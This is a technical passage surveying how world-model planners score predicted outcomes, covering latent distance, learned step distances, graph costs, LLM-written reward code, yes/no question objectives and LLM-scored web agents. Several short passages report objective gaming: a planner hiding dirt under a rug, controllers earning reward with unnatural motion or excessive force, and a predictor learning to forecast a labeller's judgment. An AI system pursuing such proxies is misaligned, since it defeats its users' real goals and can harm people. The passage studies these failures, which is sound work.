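On PointMaze, the regret almost disappears, so the picture and the distance are adequate and the predictor causes most of the regret. On Push-T, the regret barely changes, so the problem is the score itself, and the planner would choose badly among its final candidates even with a perfect predictor. Using the wrong goal makes the ranking no better than chance on the first three tasks, which confirms that the score uses the goal image. On MetaWorld, the score hardly works for these candidates, but none of them reached the goal in the available time, and Zhang and Li tested only one model there, with the small search.

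The effects of replanning fit this diagnosis. Replanning gives the planner a new observation after each action, which can correct a wrong forecast but not a misleading distance. On PointMaze, replanning with small searches that scored 1,920 plans per episode beat a single search over 9,000 plans. On Push-T, a single search over 1,920 plans succeeded in 70 of the 144 episodes, while replanning with the same number succeeded in 52.

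Part of the explanation may be how Push-T defines success. The block must be at the right place and angle, and the pusher must also end where it is in the goal image. The official goal therefore includes the pusher's position, which would be incidental in most photographs.

In a separate Push-T test by Zhang and Li, which used scripted plans and judged them only by how well the block covered its target, bypassing the predictor did help. It raised the share of cases in which the score picked the best plan from 2.4% to 20.7%, compared with 5.8% for a random ranking. But the block's target was the same in every case, and substituting the goal image from another case still gave 18.3%. The test therefore shows that the predictor loses useful information on Push-T as well, but not that the distance follows the goal. Both the plans and the definition of success differed from the earlier test, so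 it is unclear which explains the different result.

All these measurements come from the first decision in each simulated episode. Nobody can return a real robot and its surroundings to exactly the same state 64 times, so the score's ability to rank plans on real hardware remains untested.

Zhang and Li also tried to improve the score on PointMaze by training a network to estimate how many video frames separate two images. This roughly halved the regret on fixed sets of candidates, but when they used it to choose among the planner's own candidates, successes fell from 33 to 28 out of 48. Other replacements for latent distance have done better. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) reports 60 successes in 100 trials on a real robot arm with latent distance to a goal image, 85 with a learned score and the same kind of image, and 94 with a typed instruction and no image.

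## Can a learned measure of distance to the goal do better?

A planner that compares latents assumes that an outcome whose latent is close to the goal's is a few steps from the goal. The usual training does not ensure this. LeWorldModel learns to predict the next latent and to keep its latents spread out so that they don't all collapse to one value. Yu and Ye (2026) point out in *Time-to-Goal* that neither objective requires states nearer in time to the goal to have latents nearer to the goal's.

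Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that even perfect forecasts would not settle the matter. Suppose the goal's latent is (0, 0), plan A ends at (1, 0) and plan B ends at (0, 2), so A is closer. Now change the encoder so that it multiplies the first number by 10, and change the predictor so that it divides by 10, makes its usual forecast and multiplies by 10 again. The forecasts are as accurate as before, but A now ends at (10, 0) and B is closer. (LeWorldModel's spreading objective limits this kind of stretching, because it favours an equal spread in every direction, but it still doesn't tie distance to steps.)

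The obvious alternative is to count steps. Sommer and Schilling define the distance from a state $s$ to a goal $g$ as

$$d^{*}(s, g) = \min\{\,T : \text{some sequence of } T \text{ actions leads from } s \text{ to } g\,\},$$

and as infinite if no sequence does. With this number and an accurate predictor, a planner could reach a distant goal by looking one step ahead, because from any state ten steps away, some action leads to a state nine steps away.

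This distance obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third state is never shorter than the direct distance. *Learning Temporal Distances* (2024) treats this as the key property for reaching goals. But the distance can differ between the two directions. Knocking a cup off a shelf may take one step and putting it back twenty, and if the cup breaks there may be no way back. The ordinary distance between two latents is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent such cases exactly. When actions have chance outcomes, the distance can be defined in more than one way, for example as the expected time to reach the goal or as the likelihood of ever reaching it.

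### Learning the distance from logs

A recording of a robot contains examples of how long it takes to get from one state to another. If the robot was by the sofa in frame 12 and in the kitchen in frame 30, it made the trip in 18 steps. Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, trained a network on such pairs by minimizing

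$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, E\big[\big(d(s_i, s_j) - (j - i)\big)^2\big],$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the states in frames $i$ and $j$ of one recording. (They note that Leslie Kaelbling had already learned shortest-path distances in 1993, in simpler settings.)

The pairs include only trips that the agent completed, which makes risky routes look better than they are. Hartikainen and colleagues describe a two-step route on which the agent may get stuck forever and a three-step route that always works. The learned distance by the risky route is 2, even if the agent gets stuck nine times out of ten. To correct this, they train the agent to minimize the sum of the distances over the whole run, which is large when the agent gets stuck far from the goal.

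Recordings also contain detours. Suppose a robot goes from the sofa to the hall in 3 steps and then wanders for 20 more before it enters the kitchen. In another recording, it goes from the hall to the kitchen in 2 steps. Regression on the first recording puts the kitchen 23 steps from the sofa, although joining the two recordings gives a route of 5 steps.

Tian, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances*, solved this with Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. For each recorded action $a$, which took the robot from state $s$ to state $s'$, and for a chosen goal $g$, they trained a network $Q$ toward this target:

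$$Q(s, a, g) \leftarrow \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s' = g \\ \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a', g) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. Once $Q$ has converged, $Q$ equals $\gamma^{d}$, where $d$ is the number of steps still needed after taking action $a$. The rule sets $d$ to 0 if the action reaches the goal, and otherwise to 1 plus the smallest $d$ from the next state. Because the rule uses the best continuation found in any recording, it can join the first robot's trip to the hall with the second one's trip to the kitchen.

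A network trained only on goals the robot went on to reach will underestimate the distance to other goals. Tian and colleagues therefore added goals from other recordings in which the arm was in nearly the same position but the objects probably were not, which forces the network to take the objects into account. They used the learned distance to score the forecasts of a video predictor. With data from random movements only, it performed at least 50% better, in relative terms, than earlier ways of scoring such forecasts for planning.

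### Why agents get stuck in TwoRoom

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest diagnosis of what goes wrong with plain latent distance. It tests LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, a task in which a dot has to move from one room to another through a doorway. The planner reached 91% of goals 25 steps away but only 27% of those 75 steps away, even though the task should be easy because the picture depends only on the dot's position.

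In every failure they examined, the dot got stuck far from the goal. To find out why, they placed it at each of 1,882 positions, encoded the picture and measured the latent's distance to the goal's latent. For one goal that they analysed in detail, this plain distance tracked the shortest walkable path within 12 pixels of the goal, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but over the whole map the correlation was −0.17. Some areas far from the goal had low latent distances, and the search settled there. One run ended 83 pixels from the goal, at a position whose latent distance was in the lowest 3% of the map.

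Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found the same pattern in his copy of LeWorldModel and in the original weights. In his copy, the average latent distance stopped rising at about 80 units of true distance and fell beyond about 120, so a planner could reduce the latent distance by moving away from the goal. Of the 37 long-distance failures he analysed, 26 ended farther from the goal than they began.

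The latents still contain the dot's position. You et al. drew two-dimensional maps of them with several standard methods. The methods that use only each point's nearest neighbours recovered the two rooms, with correlations of up to 0.92 between distances on the map and distances in the picture. A method that tries to preserve all straight-line distances folded the rooms onto each other, and its correlation was 0.32.

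They attribute this to the latents lying near a curved surface, or manifold, inside the 192-dimensional latent space. Similarly, on a rolled-up road map, two towns on neighbouring layers can be a millimetre apart through the paper but a long way apart by road. Straight-line distance is accurate for towns that are close by road but can be badly wrong for those that are far apart.

### A distance along the surface

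You and colleagues estimate the distance along this surface with a graph, which they call the neighborhood graph cost. They build it once for each trained model:

1. Encode 5,000 training pictures, each from a different episode. Each latent becomes a node.
2. Join two nodes if each is among the other's 15 nearest, and record the straight-line distance between them as the length of the link.
3. If the graph has separate pieces, connect them with the shortest links available.
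4. Compute the shortest path $D_{ij}$ between every pair of nodes $i$ and $j$.

During planning, they find the four nodes nearest to the goal's latent $g$ and the four nearest to each forecast latent $q$. If $q$ and $g$ are within each other's neighbourhood, the cost is the straight-line distance between them. Otherwise it is the shortest route through the graph:

$$C(q, g) = \min_{i,j}\big[\lVert q - v_i \rVert + D_{ij} + \lVert v_j - g \rVert\big],$$

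where $v_i$ is one of the four nodes near $q$ and $v_j$ one of the four near $g$. The encoder, the predictor and the CEM search stay the same, and a round of planning takes at most 7% longer.

The graph is built without using actions or the order of the pictures, so its path lengths don't count steps. They can stand in for steps only if pictures with neighbouring latents are also a few steps apart. This mostly holds in TwoRoom and in Reacher, where an arm with two joints has to match a pose. At the farthest goals tested, success rose from 27% to 95% on TwoRoom and from 81% to 100% on Reacher. It rose from 35% to 51% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 13% to 28% on Push-T.

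Searching four times as many candidates did not achieve the same effect, raising the success of plain distance by at most 3.2 points. You and colleagues also tested whether the graph helps only by penalizing forecasts far from any training picture. They kept the nodes but replaced the paths between them with straight lines, and success at the farthest TwoRoom goals dropped from 95% to 41%.

The graph can still go wrong where neighbouring latents are many steps apart. In one retrained model, one of the three graphs contained two links straight through the wall, and the planner reached only 16% of the goals whose shortest path used them. Contact causes a similar problem, because a gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it but cannot lift it. The graph's links also work in both directions, so it cannot represent that a cup falls easily but is hard to put back.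 All the starts and goals used by You and colleagues came from episodes on which the model had trained, so they did not test goals unlike anything in the graph.

### Separating the cost from the forecast

A better cost might simply compensate for a bad predictor. To check this, You and colleagues bypassed the predictor, as Zhang and Li had done for fixed sets of plans, but they did so throughout the search, so every forecast was exact. The table gives success rates in percent for the farthest goals, on 100 pairs of starts and goals per task:

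| Task | Plain distance, learned predictor | Graph, learned predictor | Plain distance, exact forecasts | Graph, exact forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 24 | 94 | 19 | 100 |
| Cube | 31 | 50 | 38 | 74 |
| Push-T | 14 | 28 | 13 | 36 |

With exact forecasts, the graph beats plain distance by 23 to 81 points, so plain distance was itself causing failures. Errors in the predictor explain all of the graph's remaining failures on TwoRoom and about half of those on Cube. On Push-T, almost two thirds of attempts fail even with the graph and exact forecasts.

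On TwoRoom, planning with plain distance did slightly worse with exact forecasts than with learned ones, at all three goal distances. In many of the failures, the dot stopped beside the doorway, where any move toward the goal increases the measured distance before reducing it. Exact forecasts show this increase, so the planner keeps the dot where it is. You et al. suggest that the learned predictor's mistakes sometimes made the right move score better than it should have.

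### Retraining, rescoring and aiming nearer

Many other researchers tried to fix the same problem in 2026. You et al. sort these remedies into three families: retraining the encoder, learning a new cost for a frozen model, and choosing nearer targets.

*Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, by Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), retrains the encoder so that recorded movements follow straighter lines through latent space. If $v_t$ is the change in the latent from one frame to the next, the extra training loss is

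$$1 - \frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t \rVert\, \lVert v_{t+1} \rVert},$$

which is 0 when two successive changes point the same way. On a perfectly straight path, straight-line distance and path length are equal. With a planner that improves its actions by following gradients, success rose by 20–60% without replanning and by 20–30% with it.

*Learning Commute-Time-Preserving World Models for Planning* (2026) has a more exact target, a latent space in which ordinary distance corresponds to commute time. Commute time is the average time a random walk takes to get from one state to another and back, so it doesn't show which direction is harder.

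Retraining can also make the latents more precise. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, used a linear formula to estimate the position of a robot's hand from LeWorldModel's latents. The typical error was 3.2 cm, on a task where the hand had to end within 2 cm of its goal. They then added a training loss that made the latents encode the quantities in each task's definition of success. This raised the success rate by 3.5 points on Push-T and 5 points on stacking cubes.

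A learned cost leaves the encoder and predictor alone. Yu and Ye take three states from one recording: an anchor $z$, a near state $z_{\text{near}}$ a few steps later, and a far state $z_{\text{far}}$ later still. They train a small network to satisfy

$$d(z, z_{\text{near}}) + m \le d(z, z_{\text{far}}),$$

where $m$ is a fixed margin. Average success over four tasks rose from 32.7% to 63.0%, about as high as the best of the much larger hierarchical models they compared it with (61.7%). Their cost applies only to the last one or two states of a rollout. When they averaged it over the whole rollout, success on Cube fell to 4%, perhaps because the arm must first approach and grasp the cube, and the cost penalizes it for being far from the goal during those steps.

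Singh trained a network to predict how many frames separate two pictures. Using this prediction as the distance to the goal raised success from 26% to 98% on TwoRoom goals 100 steps away. For positions equally far apart in the room, the learned distance was 24% larger when the wall lay between them, while plain latent distance was 4% smaller. But with the original LeWorldModel weights, the learned distance reached only 34% success, while a simple linear estimate of the dot's position reached 70%. That model's forecasts drift away from the latents of real pictures, and the learned distance is unreliable on drifted forecasts even though Singh included forecasts in its training data.

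Other results suggest that a learned cost can help a lot on one task and hurt on another. Sommer and Schilling trained a cost by a method related to Q-learning and used it with CEM. Success on TwoRoom goals 100 steps away rose from 13% to 73%, but success on Reacher, with a strict tolerance, fell from 80% to 63%. Mylonas and Spyropoulos got more even results with a small adapter trained first on starts near the goal and then on starts farther away. It raised success from 54% to 98% in a two-room task and from 82% to 96% in a maze.

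The planner can also keep plain distance and aim at something closer. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, prove that a planner with perfect forecasts and a perfect short search can stay still forever if it aims at the final goal. In their example, the agent can move only forward along the curve $(s, s^2)$, and its goal is at $s = 2$. The squared distance to the goal is

$$(s - 2)^2 + (s^2 - 4)^2.$$

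At $s = -1.5$ this is about 15.3, and at $s = -1$ it is 18. Moving forward is the only way to reach the goal, but it raises the cost at first, and a search of only five small steps ends before the cost starts to fall.

Their method looks through past recordings for a stretch that begins like the current picture and ends like the goal, then aims at the picture five steps into that stretch. With the same predictor and search, average success on four tasks rose from 9.2% to 59.8%. But much of the benefit may come from having a suitable recording. Replaying the recorded actions, with a new lookup every five steps, succeeded 83.0% of the time. When Liu and colleagues first moved the agent off its recorded starting point, replay succeeded 65.6% of the time, and using the predictor to choose among eight recorded action sequences succeeded 72.3% of the time.

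These studies use different starts, goals and time limits, so their numbers can't be used to rank the three families. The choice probably depends on what is available, because nearer targets require recordings of similar trips and a learned cost requires forecasts that stay close to real latents.

### What a perfect distance leaves out

Even if a planner knew the exact number of steps between any two states, someone would still have to say which state is wanted. Hartikainen and colleagues trained a robot hand to turn a valve by 180 degrees from camera images, and in eight hours it learned the distances without any help. But the distances did not determine how far the valve should turn, so ten times a person looked at the final states of recent attempts and picked the one closest to what they had in mind. In Hara and Suzuki's stacking task, the designers decided that 2 cm was close enough.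 If the goal is a picture, even a perfect distance measure leads the planner only to a state that matches the picture.

The number of steps also doesn't measure whether a route is acceptable. If sweeping the dirt under the rug takes 10 steps and vacuuming takes 40, a planner that minimises the exact distance to a picture of a clean floor will sweep the dirt under the rug. A planner with a less accurate distance might never find that shortcut.

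A designer could make some steps add more to the distance than others. Hartikainen and colleagues' definition allows this, though they count every step as 1. If a step that breaks a vase counted as 100, the shortest route would usually go around the vase. But the designer would then need a function that recognizes a broken vase in the forecast, and would have to decide how many extra steps an unbroken vase is worth.

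## Can a goal be written as code, or as questions about the future?

An evaluator that recognizes a broken vase takes one line of code if the predictor forecasts a variable for whether the vase is broken. Engineers who plan with a physics simulator have roughly this kind of variable, because the simulator keeps a named list of objects and computes where each one goes. They can write the objective as a short program over those variables, or ask a language model to write it.

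Code can express several goals that a picture cannot. In a simulator that tracks every particle of dirt, a program can count the particles in the room, including those under the rug. A program can also require the window to be closed only if it is raining, or accept any amount of something above a minimum.

### Language models that write objectives

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, let users type instructions for a simulated four-legged robot or a robot hand. GPT-4 first described the required motion in words and then turned the description into a reward of this form:

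$$R(s, a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s, a, \psi_i)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the simulated state and $a$ the action. Each $r_i$ measures an error that engineers defined in advance, such as the gap between the robot's body height and a desired height $\psi_i$. The function $n_i$ turns the error into a penalty with weight $w_i$. GPT-4 chose only the desired values and the weights, and a planner searched for the movements with the highest total reward. The system handled 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% when the language model could only call ready-made skills.

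When GPT-4 wrote a reward function without first writing a description in words, it often rewarded an open drawer but not moving the hand toward the handle. That reward specified the goal correctly, but it gave the search little guidance until the hand reached the handle. Much of the code in a typical reward function provides such guidance.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which GPT-4 wrote reward functions from scratch. GPT-4 read the simulator's source code and proposed 16 candidates in each of five rounds. The system trained a controller on each candidate by reinforcement learning, rather than planning. It then kept the best candidate and gave GPT-4 a summary of the training so that it could improve the reward function. The final reward functions beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

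However, Eureka picked the best candidate using a measure of success that came with each task. People had already written these goals as code, and GPT-4 supplied rewards that were easier to learn from. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, use neither the success measure nor the source code. They report that the average candidate fails, so their method needs several runs to find a good one.

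The best recent results with a planner come from Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objectives as Policies*. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, divides a task into stages and writes a cost for each stage from a library of 12 terms. One of the terms penalizes too small a gap between two points:

$$r = \max(0,\; m - d)$$

Here $d$ is the gap along a chosen direction and $m$ is the smallest acceptable gap. If a robot has to push a box at least 60 mm from its starting point, a push of 40 mm leaves an error of 20 mm, while pushes of 60 mm and 90 mm both leave none.

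The planner tries the program in a simulated copy of the scene, and the language model revises it after a failure. In one trial, the task required the robot to put down an eraser, but the program for the last stage still included a term for holding it. The robot kept holding the eraser, and the language model removed the term in the next revision.

The programs succeeded in 65% of simulated trials across four tabletop tasks before any such feedback, and in 97.5% after up to five rounds. Language to Rewards, using the same new language model, succeeded in 27.5%. On a real robot arm, programs that had worked in simulation succeeded in 32 of 40 runs with the objects moved to new positions.

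### Where the variables come from

All these systems avoid the search for a diamond among unlabelled numbers because someone has already named the variables. One of Eureka's reward functions uses "object_pos" and "fingertip_pos", which the simulator's designers provided. Ma and colleagues state that the source code must expose the environment's variables.

On a real robot, other software has to estimate those variables from camera images. *CoRAL* (Cicek, Er and Oguz, 2026) lets a language model write any cost function it can build from the available positions, states and actions. A separate tracker, which has a 3D model of each object, supplies the positions. The full system succeeded in 50 of 60 simulated trials over six tasks, but in none of the 60 when a vision-language model estimated the positions instead. On the hardest task, pushing a cutting board and then picking it up, exact positions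 raised success from 5 in 10 to 7 in 10, while exact values for mass and friction made no difference.

Even a predictor learned as code may need people to name its variables. In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) had a language model work out the rules of a survival game from one playthrough. The resulting program forecasts variables such as "zombie.position", and they used it to compare strategies in simulation. But they first had to rebuild the game to expose those variables.

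Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed library in *Objectives as Policies* determines which objectives the language model can express, but removing it cut success before feedback from 65% to 35%. The names of the library's terms can also be misleading. One term counts an object as held when both fingers of the gripper touch it, so a gripper resting its fingers against a cup that stands on the table counts as holding the cup.

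### Code that runs but states the wrong goal

A program can have the right variables and still use them badly. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from systems that generate rewards, including a function meant to reward folding a chair that instead encouraged unfolding it. Cicek and colleagues found that their language model sometimes weighted one term 1,000 times as heavily as another, so the planner effectively ignored the smaller one.

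*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods like Eureka under matched conditions and examines how the resulting controllers behave. On tasks that require a humanoid robot to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 controllers earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and two human raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place earned about as much. The benchmark's designers wrote that reward by hand, so this failure did not depend on a language model.

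In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One controller scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The simulator computed that force, so the designers could have penalized it heavily. Unlike the dirt under the rug, this harm was in the forecast, but the objective gave it too little weight.

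### Forecasting answers instead of pictures

A predictor can also forecast answers to questions directly, without producing a list of positions or a picture. *Semantic World Models* (Berg, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes PaliGemma, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, to do this. Such models normally answer questions about a given image. The fine-tuned model receives the current image, a sequence of actions and a question about the state after those actions, such as "Is the red star touching the blue cube?" It outputs a probability for each answer.

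A task $\mathcal{T}$ is a list of questions $Q_i$, wanted answers $A_i^*$ and weights $W_i$. The value of the actions $a_{1:n}$, starting from the image $S$, is

$$V^{\mathcal{T}}(S, a_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} W_i \; p(A_i^* \mid S, a_{1:n}, Q_i).$$

The predictor's outputs are therefore already in words, and a new task needs only new questions. This is close to Armstrong's oracle, with a weighted sum in place of the human-level AI that judged the oracle's answers. These are three of the tasks:

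| Task | Question | Wanted answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push two blocks together | Is the first block touching the second? | Yes | 0.8 |
| | Are the two blocks closer together? | Yes | 0.2 |
| Separate two blocks | Is the robot's peg touching the centre block? | Yes | 0.6 |
| | Is the other block touching the centre block? | No | 0.4 |
| Stack two cubes (after picking up the first) | Is the first cube on top of the second? | Yes | 0.6 |
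| | Is the robot grasping the first cube? | Yes | 0.4 |

The question about closeness gives the planner some guidance before the blocks touch. To favour plans that succeed early, the planner also evaluates the questions partway through the sequence and adds up the values.

On easy tasks, a planner that sampled thousands of action sequences succeeded in 97% to 100% of trials. Sampling was too slow for harder tasks, so Berg and colleagues started from the plan of a simpler controller, which had learned from 300 expert demonstrations, and adjusted its actions step by step in the direction that raised $V$. On LangTable, a simulated table with coloured blocks, this raised average success over five pushing tasks from 14.4% to 81.6%. On OGBench, where a simulated arm stacks cubes, it raised average success over three tasks from 45.3% to 76.0%. When the search started from random actions on three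 of the pushing tasks, the success rate was 46% to 58%, so the questions can guide a search without a good first plan, though having one helps.

Berg and colleagues also tried forecasting a video frame and then asking the questions about that frame. This method averaged about 45% on the pushing tasks and 47% on stacking. The comparison slightly favours the direct answers, because generating video was so slow that the video method could consider only 160 candidates in each round of planning.

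The weights made little difference. Making them all equal lowered success by 2.4 points on LangTable and raised it by 3.3 on OGBench, and with 50 trials per task these changes could be chance. In the pushing tasks, the two questions rarely conflict, because blocks that have just come into contact have also moved closer together.

The stacking task shows how a question can conflict with the goal. A trial counts as a success only if there is a gap between the gripper and the top cube, but the wanted answer to the grasping question is "yes". Unless that "yes" is a misprint, a finished stack scores at most 0.6, while a cube that the robot is still holding in place can score 1. The method still succeeded in 62% to 84% of stacking trials, perhaps because the first plan came from a controller that had learned to release the cube.

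### Who answers the training questions?

To train the predictor, Berg and colleagues needed correct answers about many future states. They computed these from the simulator's privileged state, which includes exact object positions that the model never receives as input. A program filled in templates for ten types of question in LangTable and six in OGBench. As with reward code, the simulator's designers had supplied the variables, but this method uses them only for training, not for planning.

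A real kitchen has no such record, so Berg and colleagues tested whether Gemini Embodied Reasoning, a Google model for robotics, could answer the training questions from images. The majority vote over its repeated answers was correct 90% of the time on LangTable, 92% on OGBench and 87% on a small hand-labelled set from DROID, a collection of robot recordings. The lowest accuracy was 75%, on whether two cubes in OGBench had moved closer together. The test measured only the accuracy of the labels, and all the planning results above come from predictors trained on simulator state.

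Labels from images may also change what the predictor learns. A simulator can label a floor dirty when the dirt is under a rug, but a model given only the image will probably label it clean. A predictor trained on those labels would learn to forecast how the labelling model will label the floor, much like the human simulator in the vault example.

A language model can also write the questions for a task. When GPT-5.1 broke four longer block-pushing tasks into questions, average success was 50%, compared with 56% for questions written by hand and 4% for the starting controller. GPT-5.1's prompt included examples of the questions the predictor had trained on.

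### Can yes/no questions express any outcome?

Berg and colleagues base their design on the claim that "any desired outcome can be expressed as a set of yes/no questions". This is trivially true in one sense, because "Is this the desired outcome?" is a yes/no question. The claim is useful for a planner only if the predictor can answer the questions and the formula combines the answers correctly.

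Yes/no questions can express amounts. Suppose someone wants as many apples in a basket as possible, and let $N$ be the number that end up there. The planner can ask whether there will be at least one apple, at least two, and so on. The sum of the probabilities is exactly the expected number of apples:

$$\sum_{k \ge 1} P(N \ge k) = E[N]$$

Weighted sums fail when one aim is worth little without another. Suppose a robot has to fetch a padlock and its only key, and the owner has no use for either alone. Plan A brings both with probability 0.6 and otherwise neither. Plan B brings both with probability 0.4, only the padlock with probability 0.3, and only the key with probability 0.3. Any weighted sum with positive weights gives B the higher score, because B brings each item with probability 0.7, but A is better for the owner because it is more likely to bring both.

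| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Padlock only | 0 | 0.3 |
| Key only | 0 | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0 |
| "Will it bring the padlock?" | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| "Will it bring the key?" | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Sum of the two answers | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The sum favours plan B, but the owner should choose plan A. Changing the weights does not help, because plan B has the higher probability on both questions. Multiplying the probabilities does not help either, since it gives 0.36 for A and 0.49 for B. The two answers leave out how often the robot brings both items on the same trip.

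Asking "Will it bring both the padlock and the key?" repairs this case, with 0.6 for plan A and 0.4 for plan B. The same repair works in general. If $b$ stands for one combination of answers to all the questions, and $U(b)$ for its value to the owner, the planner can use

$$\sum_b U(b)\, P(b \mid a),$$

which is the expected score from the start of this explanation, with combinations of answers as the outcomes. Ten questions have 1,024 combinations, though most goals would need only a few of them. The predictor also has to answer compound questions accurately, and each of Berg and colleagues' training questions asks about a single fact.

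A simulator with chance events makes this easier because it produces whole outcomes, so a program can check each one for both items and then average the results. But the program has to include that check. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, most reward functions that language models write are weighted sums. A sum with one term for the padlock and one for the key would lead to the same mistake.

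Vague questions raise a different problem. "Is the green cube next to the peg?" has a definite training answer only because someone chose a cutoff distance. A question such as "Is the room tidy?" also makes the probabilities ambiguous. Suppose one plan will certainly leave the room in a state that 60% of people call tidy, while another has a 60% chance of leaving it spotless and a 40% chance of leaving it a mess. A predictor trained on people's answers could give 0.6 for both. The planner would then treat the plans as equally good, although many owners would prefer the first.

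Yu and colleagues give "walk gracefully" as an example of a task that is hard to describe in language. Even people who watch the same robot may disagree about qualities like this. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 on whether a robot had completed its task, but only 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally. A simulator has no variable for gracefulness from which to compute the training answers, so they would have to come from the judgment of a person or another model. The predictor would then be forecasting that judgment.

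## How do language models score predicted outcomes when an agent searches?

An agent that shops on the web gets its goal as a sentence, such as "find the cheapest external disk with at least 2 terabytes and put it in my basket". Turning every such request into a list of weighted questions is impractical, so designers usually give the sentence to a language model and ask it to judge each predicted outcome. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a common pattern, propose–simulate–score, which is the same planning loop as before except that a language model often performs all three steps and the predictions are plain text.

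### One step of a web task

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built a system of this kind called WebDreamer. Suppose it receives the request for a disk while the browser shows a shop's home page. It then goes through these steps:

1. The first prompt contains the request, a screenshot, a numbered list of the page's links, buttons and text boxes, and the actions the agent can take. It asks for one action. Sampling many answers gives several candidates.
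2. A second prompt asks the model to remove candidates that are very unlikely to help.
3. For each remaining candidate, a third prompt gives the screenshot and the action and asks what will appear, disappear or change on the page.
4. A fourth prompt gives the request, the earlier actions, the current page and the predicted changes. The model writes down its reasoning, then states whether the predicted page completes the task and, if not, whether the agent is on the right track. Completion counts as 1, the right track as 0.5 and anything else as 0.
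5. The program averages several such verdicts for each candidate and carries out the best one. The agent then looks at the real page and starts again.

Gu and colleagues illustrate their method with the three actions below. The predictions and verdicts are made up.

| Action | Predicted change | Verdicts in 20 samples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click "Electronics" | Links to computers, cameras and storage appear | 18 on track, 2 wrong | 0.45 |
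| Type "Disk" in the search box | Results mix hard disks with music discs | 13 on track, 7 wrong | 0.325 |
| Click "Office Products" | Links to paper, pens and printers appear | 4 on track, 16 wrong | 0.10 |

No single click can complete this task, so no action should score above 0.5. The ranking depends on how often the model answers "on track". With only one verdict per action, the first two actions would tie about 62% of the time.

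### Turning a verdict into a number

The scale of 1, 0.5 and 0 comes from *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024), which also measured the effect of averaging verdicts. On 200 web tasks, the agent succeeded 24.5% of the time without search, 28.5% when it searched with one verdict per page, and 37.0% with the average of 20 verdicts per page. With the benchmark's own check of success in place of the model's verdicts, the agent reached 43.5%, so mistaken verdicts were still causing some failures.

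One call can also give a fine-grained score if the program reads the model's probabilities. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, ask for a digit from 1 to 9 and use the expected rating,

$$s = \sum_{r=1}^{9} r\, p(r),$$

where $p(r)$ is the probability the model gives to the digit $r$. A model that puts 0.5 on 7, 0.3 on 8 and 0.2 on 5 gives a score of 6.9.

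In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) score a reasoning step by asking the language model whether it is correct and taking the probability of "Yes". They can also add the probability that the model would have proposed the step. This second probability measures how likely the model is to take the step rather than the quality of the outcome.

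A model can also compare candidates directly. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) let the model vote for the most promising of several plans when a quality, such as the coherence of a text, is hard to rate in isolation. *Generating Chain-of-Thoughts with a Pairwise-Comparison Approach* (2024) compares two steps at a time. For web agents, *WebWorld* (2026) reports substantial gains from scoring pages in pairs instead of one by one. Comparison can also be less accurate, as with one of Chen and Chen's models, Gemma-31B, which picked the best of four household actions 85.3% of the time when it rated them separately and 63.6% when it saw them together.

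A comparison also gives only an order, so it can't show that every candidate is bad. The agent in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) needs to detect this case, because when all its candidates get low scores, it sends the reasons back to the model that proposed the candidates and has it generate new ones.

Finally, designers can train the scorer. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to estimate progress, defined as the number of steps taken divided by the length of a recorded solution. The agent's success rate was 13.5% with this scorer and 12.7% with a prompted GPT-4o-mini.

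### From puzzles to web pages

Hao and colleagues' method, Reasoning via Planning (RAP), used one LLaMA model to propose steps, predict their results and help score them. It organized the search as a tree, in which each node is a predicted state and each branch an action. To decide which branch to explore next, it used a standard rule from Monte Carlo tree search:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}\, \right]$$

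Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of times the search has visited $s$, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it has tried $a$ there, and $w$ sets how strongly it favours actions it has rarely tried. Suppose $w$ is 1 and the search has visited a state ten times. An action with $Q = 0.6$ and eight tries scores 1.14, while one with $Q = 0.5$ and two tries scores 1.57, so the search explores the second. When a path ends, the program uses the rewards along it to update the $Q$ values of the actions on that path.

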